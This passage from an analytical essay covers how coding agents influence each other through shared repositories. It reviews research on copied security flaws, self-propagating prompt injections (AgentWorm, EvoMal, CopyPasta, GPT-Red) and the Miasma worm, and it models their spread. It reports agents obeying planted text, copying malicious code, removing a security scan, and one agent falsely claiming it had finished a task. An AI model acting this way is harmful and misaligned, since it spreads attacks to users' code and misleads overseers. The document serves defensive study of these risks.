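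Premise 2 is only that what an agent reads can change what it does, and the replay supports this even where the attacks failed. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the 43 hidden instructions, but it returned no answer in 22 runs, compared with only 6 when the hidden text was removed. The hidden text therefore seems to have stopped the agent from doing its job in most of those 22 runs.

All of these rates also come from hostile text, which laboratories train their models to resist. Agents have little reason to refuse ordinary requests from peers, which are usually harmless and related to the work. For example, the pull request template for Fleet, a software project, contains a hidden request for any agent filling it in to name its tool and model. The agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined.

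## How existing code influences agents without any instruction

Unlike the hidden text in Fleet's pull request template, most of a repository is code that contains no requests, but it still influences agents a great deal. An agent that finds five pages of a web shop built one way will probably build the sixth the same way.

### Signals and cues

Biologists distinguish between signals and cues, two ways one organism can inform another. Maynard Smith and Harper (2003) define a signal as something that changes the behavior of others, evolved because it does so, and works because the receivers evolved to respond to it. A flower's scent is usually a signal, according to *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals*, because it evolved to attract pollinators. A cue also informs, but it exists for some other reason. For example, mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide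 in their breath, which people exhale as waste.

Code doesn't evolve in this sense, so signals and cues in a repository have to be distinguished by why an agent wrote something. When the reviewing agent comments that a test is missing, it does so to get one added, so the comment is a signal. The bug-fixing agent writes a date-formatting function to make the invoices correct, so another agent that reads the function to learn how the project handles dates is using a cue.

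A comment in code can be a signal or a cue. An explanation for future readers is a signal, while old code that a programmer has commented out is mostly a cue. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. They then took 1,000 files with a known defect, cut out the defective lines, put them back nearby as a comment, and had two coding assistants fill the gap. The assistants wrote more defective code than without the comment. Telling them to ignore the comment reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. These assistants ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better.

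A note that an agent keeps for itself is a signal to its next session and a cue to any other agent that opens the file. Mistakes in such notes can outlast the notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen when an agent draws a wrong rule from its experience, stores it and follows it on later tasks. When the agent then reviews the records of those tasks for lessons, it may arrive at the same wrong rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. The tasks were simulated housework, shopping and science experiments, not coding, and the evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove the mechanism. But mistakes can persist in a repository in a similar way, because deleting a bad function doesn't remove the code that other agents modelled on it.

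### Agents that copy security flaws

An operator might expect existing code to have little authority because agent software doesn't present it as instructions. Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a statement that its instructions override any default behavior, and Codex labels the content of AGENTS.md as instructions. Existing code, as *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out, reaches the model only as tool output.

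Existing code has a large influence on agents even without any instruction. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only how secure the surrounding code was.

Their first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 specifications in four programming frameworks. In each task, the agent wrote a new backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. Neighboring folders contained up to five finished applications that the agent did not need and the request did not mention. In one version these applications were secure, in another they had kinds of flaws that the new application could also have, and in a third there were none. The experimenters then tested whether each new application worked and whether known attacks succeeded against it.

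Insecure neighbors lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbors. The drop was 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 4.5 for GLM 5.3, with GPT-5.6 Sol in between. Secure neighbors raised the share by 4.4 points on average. These effects are small, and with 288 runs per model in each version, any one of the drops could be due to chance. But all three models did worse with insecure neighbors and better with secure ones than with none.

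The second experiment used real projects written in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or write the wrong part of its memory. Sun's team chose 20 places where such a flaw had once existed, across five projects including the video software FFmpeg. They removed the code there and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. They tested the result by building the program and running it on an input known to trigger the old flaw.

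With insecure examples, the share of secure results fell for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one case, it had to write code for a smart card program and opened a file with similar logic. The agent included a check that the data would fit when that file had one and left it out when the file didn't.

Unlike the backend tasks, the C and C++ tasks had no version without related code, so the 35.4 points combine the harm from bad examples with the benefit from good ones. The comparable figure for the backend tasks is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the figures differ because an agent filling a gap in a real project has to study the surrounding code, whereas agents doing the backend tasks could ignore the neighboring applications.

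The agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than general carelessness. When the neighbors had only flaws that could not occur in the new application, its security changed little and in no consistent direction.

### Prompts, reviews and warnings

Instructions changed how much the agents copied but did not stop the copying. The table gives the range of gaps across the five models on the C and C++ tasks.

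| Addition to the request | Gap between secure and insecure examples |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the structure and style of the existing code | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't copy bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security | 11 to 32 points |

With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 100% of the time when the examples were secure, but only 68% of the time when they were not. On the backend tasks, secure neighboring code also helped less when agents were warned about copying bugs than when they were asked to follow the existing style. The warning therefore seems to have made agents rely less on existing code in general, rather than helping them tell good examples from bad ones.

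The models could recognize most of the flaws they copied. When three of them were asked whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. The experimenters also asked, in a separate copy of each conversation, why the model had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the model replied that it had followed code elsewhere in the project, which had a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong, but this one is consistent with the controlled comparison.

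The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its vulnerable results and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%; the other three models never did. Routinely asking for a review might catch many of these flaws. But the experimenters asked only about vulnerable code, so the 69.9% detection rate doesn't measure how often the models would falsely report bugs in sound code.

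### Conventions and unfinished work

Agents copy harmless conventions even more reliably. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied choices where either option works, such as whether a program sends an identifier as a number or as text. In a small test project without relevant examples, four agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing code did the opposite, they abandoned that default in 359 of 360 trials.

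Agents in this part of the study had instructions to follow the project's conventions, so the second figure partly measures obedience. The team then repeated the comparison in four real open-source projects without that instruction. All 945 working solutions that the team could classify handled errors the way nearby code did. For response format, the second choice examined, 85% of 417 solutions matched nearby code.

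Agents copied patterns from nearby code far more often than from distant code. In the test project, they adopted a pattern 96% of the time when three examples of it were in files for the same part of the program, but 4% of the time when the three examples were in files for a different but similar part. A pattern introduced by one agent may therefore spread quickly within a folder but hardly at all beyond it.

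A written rule can override the examples in existing code. In one test on the real projects, all the nearby code sent its data without an outer wrapper. None of 120 runs added a wrapper unprompted, but 117 of 120 added one correctly after the experimenters put a rule in the instruction file. This worked better than Sun's warnings, probably because the rule named the format to use, while an agent given a general warning about bugs still has to work out which parts of the code are wrong.

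Agents also inherit each other's idea of what a task involves. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete but its work failed hidden tests. It then gave the same tasks to five other agents, once from the original starting point and once with the first agent's work in place. The five agents received only the original request, with no indication that anything was wrong.

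On the larger of the two task sets, the inherited work already passed 98.4% of the tests in the median case, yet the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. All of the agents looked at the inherited changes, but they rarely changed files that the first agent had wrongly left alone. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the work, ran the project's tests, changed nothing, and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." It had passed all 11 of the failing hidden tests when it started from scratch.

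Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. Taking over from another agent may often help, but they included only failed work, so the drop is not the average effect.

### A missing check becomes the house style

Suppose the bug-fixing agent at the example company repairs the page where customers download their invoices. The new version finds an invoice by its number but doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The tests only download a customer's own invoices, so they pass, and a person merges the change.

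The documentation agent then updates the manual's instructions for adding a page to the shop. It bases its sample on the newest page, so the sample also lacks the check. The reviewing agent finds that the sample matches the existing code and approves it as the project's usual practice. A week later, a new session of the bug-fixing agent has to add a page for receipts. It finds the invoice page in the same folder and the sample in the manual, and it leaves out the check as well.

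No published study covers this whole sequence, and Sun and colleagues tested only a single round of copying. But each step is plausible. For example, models often miss mistakes when they review finished code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models judge correct and incorrect solutions to the same requests. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect solutions. The other three were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These were ordinary mistakes rather than security flaws, and a reviewer told specifically to check who can see which invoice would probably do better.

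Once the receipts page exists, the flaw also looks more like a deliberate choice than an oversight. In the backend experiment, five neighbors had a stronger effect than one when the request told agents to follow the existing style.

### Does this count as communication?

Most of this influence isn't communication in the strict biological sense. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* explains that communication requires both a signal and a response that evolved to go with it. This excludes cues and coercion, such as pushing another animal out of the way. The bug-fixing agent wrote the invoice page so that customers could download invoices, and it wasn't trying to affect other agents.

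The sample in the manual is different because the documentation agent wrote it for readers to follow. From that point on, a signal carried the flaw, even though no agent meant to pass it on. Models learn to write code that people find readable, so the names and layout of a function exist partly for their effect on readers, but this doesn't apply to a check that the agent forgot. The code alone may not show whether the agent forgot the check, because an agent that left it out on purpose could have written exactly the same lines.

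The agents aren't isolated, whatever anyone intended. Without the bug-fixing agent's commands, the documentation agent would have seen a different invoice page, so noninterference fails. Li's experiment comes close to testing this directly, since it runs an agent on the same request with and without another agent's earlier work. It also compares what the second agent does, not just what it sees, which is more than noninterference requires.

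If the company removed every injected instruction from the repository, the invoice page would stay the same, because it contains none, and the receipts page would still lack its check. A search for secret messages would also find nothing. Removing injections would stop text written to copy itself from agent to agent, but it would not isolate the agents.

### The reply from ordinary teamwork

A programmer might call all of this normal teamwork, since new employees learn a project's habits by reading its code, and a team whose members ignored each other's work would produce a mess. Existing code can influence agents too little as well as too much. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents often ignore existing code and write new code that duplicates it. If the original has a bug, a developer may fix it there and miss the copy. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*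 (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents' changes can pass the tests and still break a project's rules for contributions.

The influence is also mostly harmless when the existing code is correct. Cuadron and Gupta compared agents that built on their own earlier code with agents that built on human code, using only code that had passed hidden tests. The agents' average success rate on the next request was only about one point lower when they built on their own code.

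The reply is right that operators should want this influence, but it also means the agents are not isolated. This matters most when an operator relies on one agent to check another. At the example company, the reviewing agent approved the sample because it matched a page that the bug-fixing agent had written, so its approval added little to the bug-fixing agent's own judgment. A human team has the same problem when a new reviewer learns what is normal from the code under review. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing known flaws before giving agents new work in the same code, and their results with secure neighboring code suggest that the corrected code would serve as a good example.

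## When an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent

The invoice page's missing check spread because each agent used the existing code as a model, even though nobody had asked for copies. A prompt injection can spread in a similar way if it includes a request to copy it. Each agent that obeys then leaves another copy for other agents to read.

### Three conditions

A self-propagating injection meets three conditions:

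1. It persists, so the text is still there after the session that produced it has ended.
2. It makes an agent that reads it produce a copy.
3. The copy reaches a new reader.

The comment about "marmalade" meets only the first condition. An agent that obeys it writes one odd word but doesn't copy the comment anywhere. Suppose the comment also contained an instruction to include it in everything the agent writes. A copy in the manual would meet the third condition because the other agents at the example company read the manual, but a copy in a chat window would not, since only the user reads it.

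An injection can do a lot of harm without spreading. If 1,000 agents read one README with a planted request and 300 obey, there are 300 victims but only one text, and deleting it ends the attack. Once agents have copied the request elsewhere, deleting the original leaves the copies in place, and each copy can start the spread again.

Ordinary malware can look much like a self-propagating injection. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and some recent worms plant settings in a repository so that a coding agent's software launches them. A worm that needs only the agent's software would keep spreading even if every model ignored planted text, but a self-propagating injection would stop.

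Text can also spread among agents without an attacker injecting it. On OpenAI's second message board, agents repeated a false warning about the scorer and copied each other's mailboxes because they thought it useful. The warning and the mailboxes both persisted, were copied and reached new readers.

### From email assistants to coding agents

In March 2024, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi) presented Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II targeted email assistants that look up old messages before writing a reply. Text in an incoming email made the assistant copy that text into outgoing mail, where the recipient's assistant could pick it up. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Morris II as an exercise rather than an incident. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the assistants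 were simplified and that the spread ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the poisoned message.

Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the idea to teams of agents. One agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's input, so a text that makes each agent repeat it in its answer spreads from agent to agent. The agents were supposed to read each other's messages, which met the third condition.

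The next two demonstrations involved code. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, from August 2025, describes a single planted text that worked on four coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. The text only had to get an agent to run a program, which then added the text to the developer's other repositories.

Each hop needed a developer to fetch an infected repository and run an agent on it, as well as a flaw that let planted text run any command. In three of the four products, the agent could rewrite its own configuration, which Embrace The Red calls a common design flaw that is easy to avoid. The vendors had fixed all four products by the time the post appeared. AgentHopper also asked its author for approval before touching each repository, so it never spread unsupervised. The model made none of the copies, but a model that ignored planted text would have stopped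 AgentHopper at any hop.

In September 2025, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated CopyPasta, an attack that relies on the model to copy the planted text. The text was disguised as a software license with terms that applied to every file in the project. According to a news item on MEXC, HiddenLayer had Cursor's agent create tests for a repository containing the text, and the agent copied the text into the new test file. Other coding assistants were also vulnerable.

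CopyPasta relied on an agent's ability to add comments to files it can edit, not on a bug in the usual sense, so vendors had no single fault to repair. It also relied on people, because someone had to ask for the tests. The copy was in a single new file, and someone would have had to carry that file into another project before an agent there could read it.

OpenAI found the same behavior in June 2026 while testing its own models. It had built GPT-Red, which it describes as a model that attacks other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. For these tests, OpenAI added the goal of getting the injection repeated somewhere public. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied such injections into emails, files and code comments. In one example, the agent also removed a security scan from a project's build script.

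Most of the vulnerable models were research versions based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, though a longer attack through the messaging service Slack worked on GPT-5.5. All the actions were simulated. The published examples also end with one agent producing a copy, so they provide little evidence about whether a second agent would have obeyed it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the same findings, adds that OpenAI has seen no sign of these attacks outside its training environments. The company now trains new models to resist them.

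### AgentWorm and the length of a chain

Zhang's team tested whether an infection can spread through several agents in succession. They used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the altered Cline release had installed. OpenClaw runs on its user's computer, takes part in group chats and loads an AGENTS.md file at the start of every session. The test agents shared no files and could communicate only through simulated chat channels.

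The researchers infected one agent directly, then gave it up to three attempts of eight turns each to infect another through conversation. They counted the second agent as infected if it saved the planted text in its AGENTS.md, acted on it after a restart, and then included it in an answer to an ordinary message. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% met all three criteria. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

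Repeating the attack made it more likely to succeed. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. In a separate test of 90 infections, no agent corrected itself, and the injected text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts in every case.

The team also followed chains of up to five hops. The table shows the results for Minimax-M2.5, with 30 chains for each route.

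| What the infected agent passed on | Success in a single infection | Average chain length (maximum five) | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 66% | 4.1 | 86% |
| The name of an add-on | 91% | 4.8 | 96% |
| The text itself, in a message | 96% | 3.0 | 74% |

Sending the text directly worked best for a single infection but produced the shortest chains. Each model reworded the text a little as it passed it on, and an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. A link or an add-on doesn't change this way, because every agent fetches the same content. Git also copies files exactly, so text in a repository can change only if an agent retypes it.

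In one defense relevant to coding agents, Zhang and colleagues restricted which shell commands an agent could run. This stopped the harmful action completely, but 70% of agents still passed the injected instruction on, compared with 76% without the restriction. An operator who watched only for damage would have missed that the instruction was still spreading.

Running each agent's tools in a sandbox reduced infections to zero, because the agents' changes to AGENTS.md disappeared with the container. But none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations the team found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

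The three agents at the example company already work in containers, but the containers would protect them much less. A coding agent pushes its work to the repository before its container disappears, and that push can include an edited AGENTS.md. The sandbox removes the first condition only if the agent can't save its changes anywhere else.

Real chat channels would probably slow AgentWorm down, because they contain a lot of unrelated conversation and people reading them might notice one agent telling another to change its configuration. Zhang and colleagues accept both points and expect lower rates outside the laboratory.

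### EvoMal and copies that outlast the original

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a setup closer to a shared repository, in which coding agents keep a library of small tools. For each task, an agent sees the five existing tools that best match it, writes a new tool and adds it to the library. The researchers planted eight malicious tools among 232 harmless ones. Agents could read the planted tools but not run them, so the harmful code could take effect only if an agent wrote it into a new tool.

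All six models stored new tools containing the planted code, doing so between 20.3% and 41.8% of the time on 153 tasks from a standard set of real programming problems. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as at the start. Nearly all the copies also worked when the agent ran them, although the planted code was a harmless stand-in that could reach only the test computer.

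The planted tools contained a block of harmful code, a written request to copy it, and structure that made it look like a required part of any tool. When the researchers removed the structure and then the request, the share of tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the block fell from 41.8% to 22.2% and then to 11.1%. So the model sometimes copied the harmful code without any encouragement, much as the agents in Sun's experiments copied neighboring insecure code.

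Wu's team then let the library change over five rounds, replacing half of it each time with tools the agents had just written. In one version, they removed the eight planted tools after the first round, as an operator would after discovering an attack. The infection survived in three of the six models. The share of tasks that produced a malicious tool rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 29.4% with Gemma 4, and held steady with Devstral. The infection faded slowly with GPT-OSS and immediately with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

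DeepSeek's model is in the last group even though it had copied the planted code most often. The tools it wrote around the code were so specific to one task that they never matched a later one. The copies persisted, but later agents didn't see them, so the third condition wasn't met. Qwen's tools were general and kept turning up as matches for unrelated tasks, so later agents saw them about 65% of the time.

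The setup favored copying. Every task ended with a request for a reusable tool, every new tool entered the library without review, and the researchers had selected tasks that resembled the planted tools. DeepSeek's rate was 41.8% on the selected tasks and 25.8% across all 500. Adding four lines to the agents' instructions, telling them to distrust blocks that demand copying, cut the rate to 6.7% or less in every test. But the finding about removal doesn't depend much on the exact rates. Once agents have written their own versions under names they chose themselves, those versions remain after an operator deletes the attacker's files.

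### Miasma

The Miasma worm used coding agents to spread on the public internet in June 2026. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* reports at least 89 infected npm packages in three waves between June 1 and 5. The first wave hit 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. The attackers got in with a stolen session cookie, a file that keeps a user logged in. The cookie had been on underground markets for seven weeks.

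*Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, analyzes the attack's June 3 wave, which reached 57 packages in less than two hours. The harmful program started as soon as someone installed an infected package. With no language model involved, it collected passwords and access tokens from the computer, looked up which other packages the victim could publish, and released infected versions of them.

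On the same day, the worm also went directly into code repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found it in more than 120 of them. In the commits that SafeDep examined most closely, the worm had added its program together with five ways of launching it:

- settings for Claude Code that run a command when a session opens
- the same kind of settings for Gemini CLI
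- a task that the code editor VS Code runs when someone opens the folder
- a replacement for the project's test command
- a rule for Cursor's agent, which asks it to run the program.

Only the Cursor rule needs a model to obey injected text. The settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI take effect before the model reads anything. An agent may run the test command, but it is then following its own user's request, as in the experiments by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues.

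The copying didn't need a model either. Five repositories belonging to one maintainer received the same commit within 49 seconds, which suggests the attacker used a script. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, GitHub's logs later confirmed that the attacker had used a stolen access token. The maintainer had replaced his tokens and reinstalled both his laptops in May, but the stolen token kept working because the authorization behind it was still valid.

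None of Miasma's spread through packages depended on a model obeying text. In the repositories, obedience could account for some of the launches but none of the copying. Nobody has published how many victims each launcher produced, so the exact share that depended on obedience is unknown. But if every model had ignored the rule for Cursor, the worm would still have had four of its five launchers. By the test above, Miasma was ordinary malware that used agents' settings to start.

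The worm's source code, which appeared on GitHub a few days later, fits this reading. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* lists routes through three package registries, code repositories, automated jobs and remote logins. Nearly all of these routes rely on stolen credentials. The code could also plant settings for 13 AI coding tools. The code's documentation describes several of the routes as untested.

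Miasma still shows how an infection can persist. On June 11, eight days after the attack on repositories, SafeDep found the worm in 123 repositories, on 665 branches. Seventy percent of the repositories on SafeDep's first public list were still infected. Some maintainers had cleaned the main branch but overlooked others, where the worm had backdated its commits and signed them with the maintainers' names. Nobody had merged those branches, but anyone who opened one in certain programs could restart the worm.

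### What has spread outside tests

Of the cases with published evidence, only Miasma is known to have spread beyond its creators' control, and it also depended least on models.

| Case | Where it spread | What made the copies | Would it stop if models ignored planted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, Prompt Infection (2024) | Test systems | The model | Yes |
| AgentHopper (2025) | Its author's repositories, with approval for each | A program that the agent had run | Yes |
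| CopyPasta (2025) | A test repository | The model | Yes |
| OpenAI's injections (2026) | Simulated emails, files and messages | The model, once per example | Yes |
| AgentWorm (2026) | Simulated chat channels | The model | Yes |
| EvoMal (2026) | A test library of tools | The model | Only partly, since some copying was imitation |
| Miasma (2026) | Public packages and repositories | A program with stolen credentials | No |

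An attacker with a stolen token has little need to persuade agents, because a script copies files faster and more reliably than a model does. This may be one reason no self-propagating injection has turned up in the wild. That is less reassuring for an operator whose agents hold no useful credentials. A program like Miasma would have less to steal there, but text that persuades agents to copy it using the access they already have would still work.

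### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. For a planted text, R is the average number of new infections that one infected agent or repository causes. In a simple model, it is a product of three factors:

R = number of readers × chance that a reader obeys × chance that obeying produces a readable copy

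Suppose that eight agents read each copy, that each has a 0.3 chance of obeying, and that an agent that obeys has a 0.4 chance of leaving a copy where others will read it. These figures are invented. They give

R = 8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.96

The first case then causes 0.96 new cases on average, those cause 0.96² = 0.92 more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the numbers shrink and the total is finite:

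1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.96, the total is 1 / 0.04, or 25 cases including the first. Now suppose that code review stops half of the copies. The last factor falls from 0.4 to 0.2, R falls to 0.48, and the total is 1 / 0.52, or about 2. A defense that misses every second copy has prevented more than 90% of the cases. (Whether review really stops half is another matter.)

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit. With ten readers instead of eight, R would be 1.2, and each generation would be larger than the one before until no new readers were left.

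When R is close to 1, a small change in the chance of obeying greatly changes the total. If that chance were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the total would be 5 cases instead of 25. If it were 0.32, R would be 1.02 and the text could keep spreading. Nobody can measure a model's obedience that precisely, so the predicted total of 25 is an unreliable forecast. It is more useful to know which factor an operator can lower most easily.

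The average of 25 is also a poor description of a typical outbreak. Each of the eight readers has a 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 chance of becoming a new case. If they act independently, the chance that none becomes a case is 0.88⁸, or about 36%. So more than a third of outbreaks would end with the first copy, while a few would grow far beyond 25.

The published estimates are much higher than 0.96. Zhang and colleagues multiply the success rate in their tests by five, assuming an infected agent meets five others per round of conversation. This gives 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. The number of meetings is a guess, and the result counts new infections in one round rather than over the whole life of an infection. They also modelled an operator who cleans half the infected agents each round. Between 37% and 58% of agents still stayed infected, depending on the model. The same cleaning rate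 ended the outbreak if each agent met only one other per round.

An injected instruction would need far more readers to spread among models that resist injections better. In the public competition described earlier, attempts succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. If the chance of a readable copy stays at 0.4, R reaches 1 with about 30 readers per copy at the higher rate and 500 at the lower one. A popular public project may have that many readers, but a company with three agents doesn't. Fewer readers might be enough, though, because a request to copy a harmless-looking notice may well succeed more often than the attacks in that competition.

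### Where the simple model fails

The formula assumes that readers decide independently, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model. A chance of 0.3 could mean that each agent obeys any given text three times in ten, or that all the agents obey the same three texts in ten and ignore the rest. In the second case, R is 8 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.2 for the texts that work and zero for the others. An operator who calculated 8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.96 and felt fairly safe would underestimate how far the working texts spread, and an attacker who can try several texts would soon find one that works. Using different models for different agents should help, since a text that works on one model may fail on another.

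It also assumes an unlimited supply of new readers. The example company has only three agents, so it can't have 25 infected ones. A single merged file could reach all three without any copying, and after that, another copy in the same repository adds little. To spread further, the text has to be carried into another repository, for example by a package, a person who reuses a file, or an agent that works in both repositories.

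The three factors can change as the text spreads. AgentWorm's messages became less persuasive with every hop. In EvoMal, Wu and colleagues multiplied three similar factors: how often agents copy a tool they see, how often later tasks bring it up, and how likely it is to stay in the library. Their formula predicted that the infection would sustain itself with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the infection collapsed. The copies were probably so similar that they competed for the same few places in the search results, so each reached fewer agents than a single copy tested alone.

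R also doesn't measure how fast an infection spreads. A script can infect five repositories in under a minute, whereas CopyPasta spreads only when someone asks an agent for new files. Slow spread gives people a chance to notice, but a repository keeps old text indefinitely. A copy on a forgotten branch may have no readers for months and then several in one afternoon, when someone asks an agent to find out what the branch was for. An estimate of R from the first week would leave out any infections that copy caused later.

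## What code review can and cannot stop

Premise 3 is that nothing removes one agent's influence on another between the first agent's writing and the second agent's reading. Code review is the most likely exception. In the outbreak example, a review that stopped half the copies prevented more than 90% of the cases. Whether real review is nearly that effective depends on what a forge's rules cover and how much reviewers notice.

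### Rules a forge can enforce

In a repository without special rules, anyone with write access can change the main version directly. To prevent this, a company can make the main version a protected branch, which accepts a change only under certain conditions. The table lists the main options in GitHub's *About protected branches*.

| Rule | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
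| Basic protection | Deleting the branch or overwriting its history | Ordinary changes |
| Required approvals | Merging before enough people with write access have approved | Anything those people approve |
| Dismissal of outdated approvals | Merging new changes under an old approval | Changes that someone approves again |
| Code owners | Changing certain files without approval from a designated owner | Anything that a single owner approves |
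| Required status checks | Merging while an automated test or scan is failing | Faults that no check looks for, and checks that report "skipped" |

A company names its code owners in the CODEOWNERS file. GitHub asks them for a review when a pull request changes one of their files, but not while the pull request is a draft. If the example company made its lead developer the owner of AGENTS.md, the documentation agent would need the lead developer's approval to get its line about dates merged. GitHub's *About code owners* advises giving the CODEOWNERS file an owner too, since a change to that file can change who has to approve changes to the other files.

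Some defaults are looser than a company might expect. Administrators are exempt from the rules unless the company changes the default, so an agent shouldn't run with an administrator's credentials. Anyone with write access can set the result of a status check, unless the company accepts results only from a particular app. The reviewing agent may also have write access, so a company that wants a person to approve every change has to make sure the agent's approval doesn't count.

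### Merging and reading

These rules apply when someone pushes to a branch or merges into it. They don't limit what an agent reads, which depends on its access and its task. Other agents can read issues, comments, unmerged branches and the logs of automated jobs before any reviewer has acted.

Code review relies on agents reading unmerged text. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of agents' pull requests, includes an example in which GitHub's Copilot agent opened a pull request, a person commented on it, and the agent changed its code in response while the pull request was still open.

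An unintended effect can happen the same way. Suppose the example company protects its main branch and requires one human approval. The bug-fixing agent opens a pull request that makes the invoice page faster and adds the comment "Nobody uses the old date format any more, so support for it can go." The comment is wrong because two large customers still use that format.

At 10:05 the reviewing agent reads the comment and asks for the old format's tests to be removed. An automated job that collects the discussion for the release notes prints both remarks in its log. At 10:20 the documentation agent reads through the open pull requests to prepare the manual for the next release and deletes the old format from its draft. At 11:00 a new session of the bug-fixing agent reads the log while investigating a failed job. It opens an issue proposing to drop the old format from payment reminders as well.

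At 14:00 a person finally reviews the pull request, remembers the two customers and rejects it. The rules have kept the mistake out of the main version, but it is also in a review comment, a log, a draft of the manual and an issue. The person can stop later changes that repeat the mistake, but only by recognizing it each time, and neither the draft nor the issue mentions the pull request where the mistake began. Rejecting the pull request doesn't delete its text, so an agent may find the original comment months later.

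A pull request often waits four hours or more for a person to review it, while another agent can read a comment within seconds. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review was 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the second half.

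### What human reviewers notice

Human code reviewers spend much of their attention on things other than hidden instructions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which most of the issues reviewers raised concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to change later. In the paper's own data, people were better than AI reviewers at noticing maintainability problems and worse at noticing severe bugs. A reviewer focused on maintainability may miss a sentence meant for an agent, as did the 15 people in Kao's study who checked READMEs for clarity.

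Security flaws are also easy to miss. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw with 374 that had missed one, all from the open-source operating system Chromium OS. Reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognize from a few lines of code, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, and to miss flaws that show only when the code runs or that can't be spotted without knowing a larger part of the program, such as how it manages logins. Reviewers would probably also tend to miss the missing check on the example company's invoice page, because they would have to know the check is needed to notice that it isn't there.

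The chance of catching a flaw fell as a change touched more directories. It also fell with the number of reviews a person had done before, which surprised Paul and colleagues. (The two numbers, 516 and 374, don't give a detection rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately.)

Yu and colleagues found a related pattern in reviews of agents' work from 2025. As people gained experience with agent pull requests, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell during these months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study couldn't rule this out because it didn't measure code quality. But people who became more approving also tended to comment less, which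 suggests that they were checking less carefully.

### More pull requests than people can read

AIDev lists 932,791 pull requests by agents in 116,211 repositories. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that an average of 43.2 million pull requests, including those by people, were merged each month. In the newsletter post *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, basilsworkshop puts the monthly figure at 90 million by spring 2026, attributing the number to GitHub's technology chief and the growth to agents. GitHub acknowledges in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) that the volume has strained some projects, and it now lets maintainers limit the number of open pull requests.

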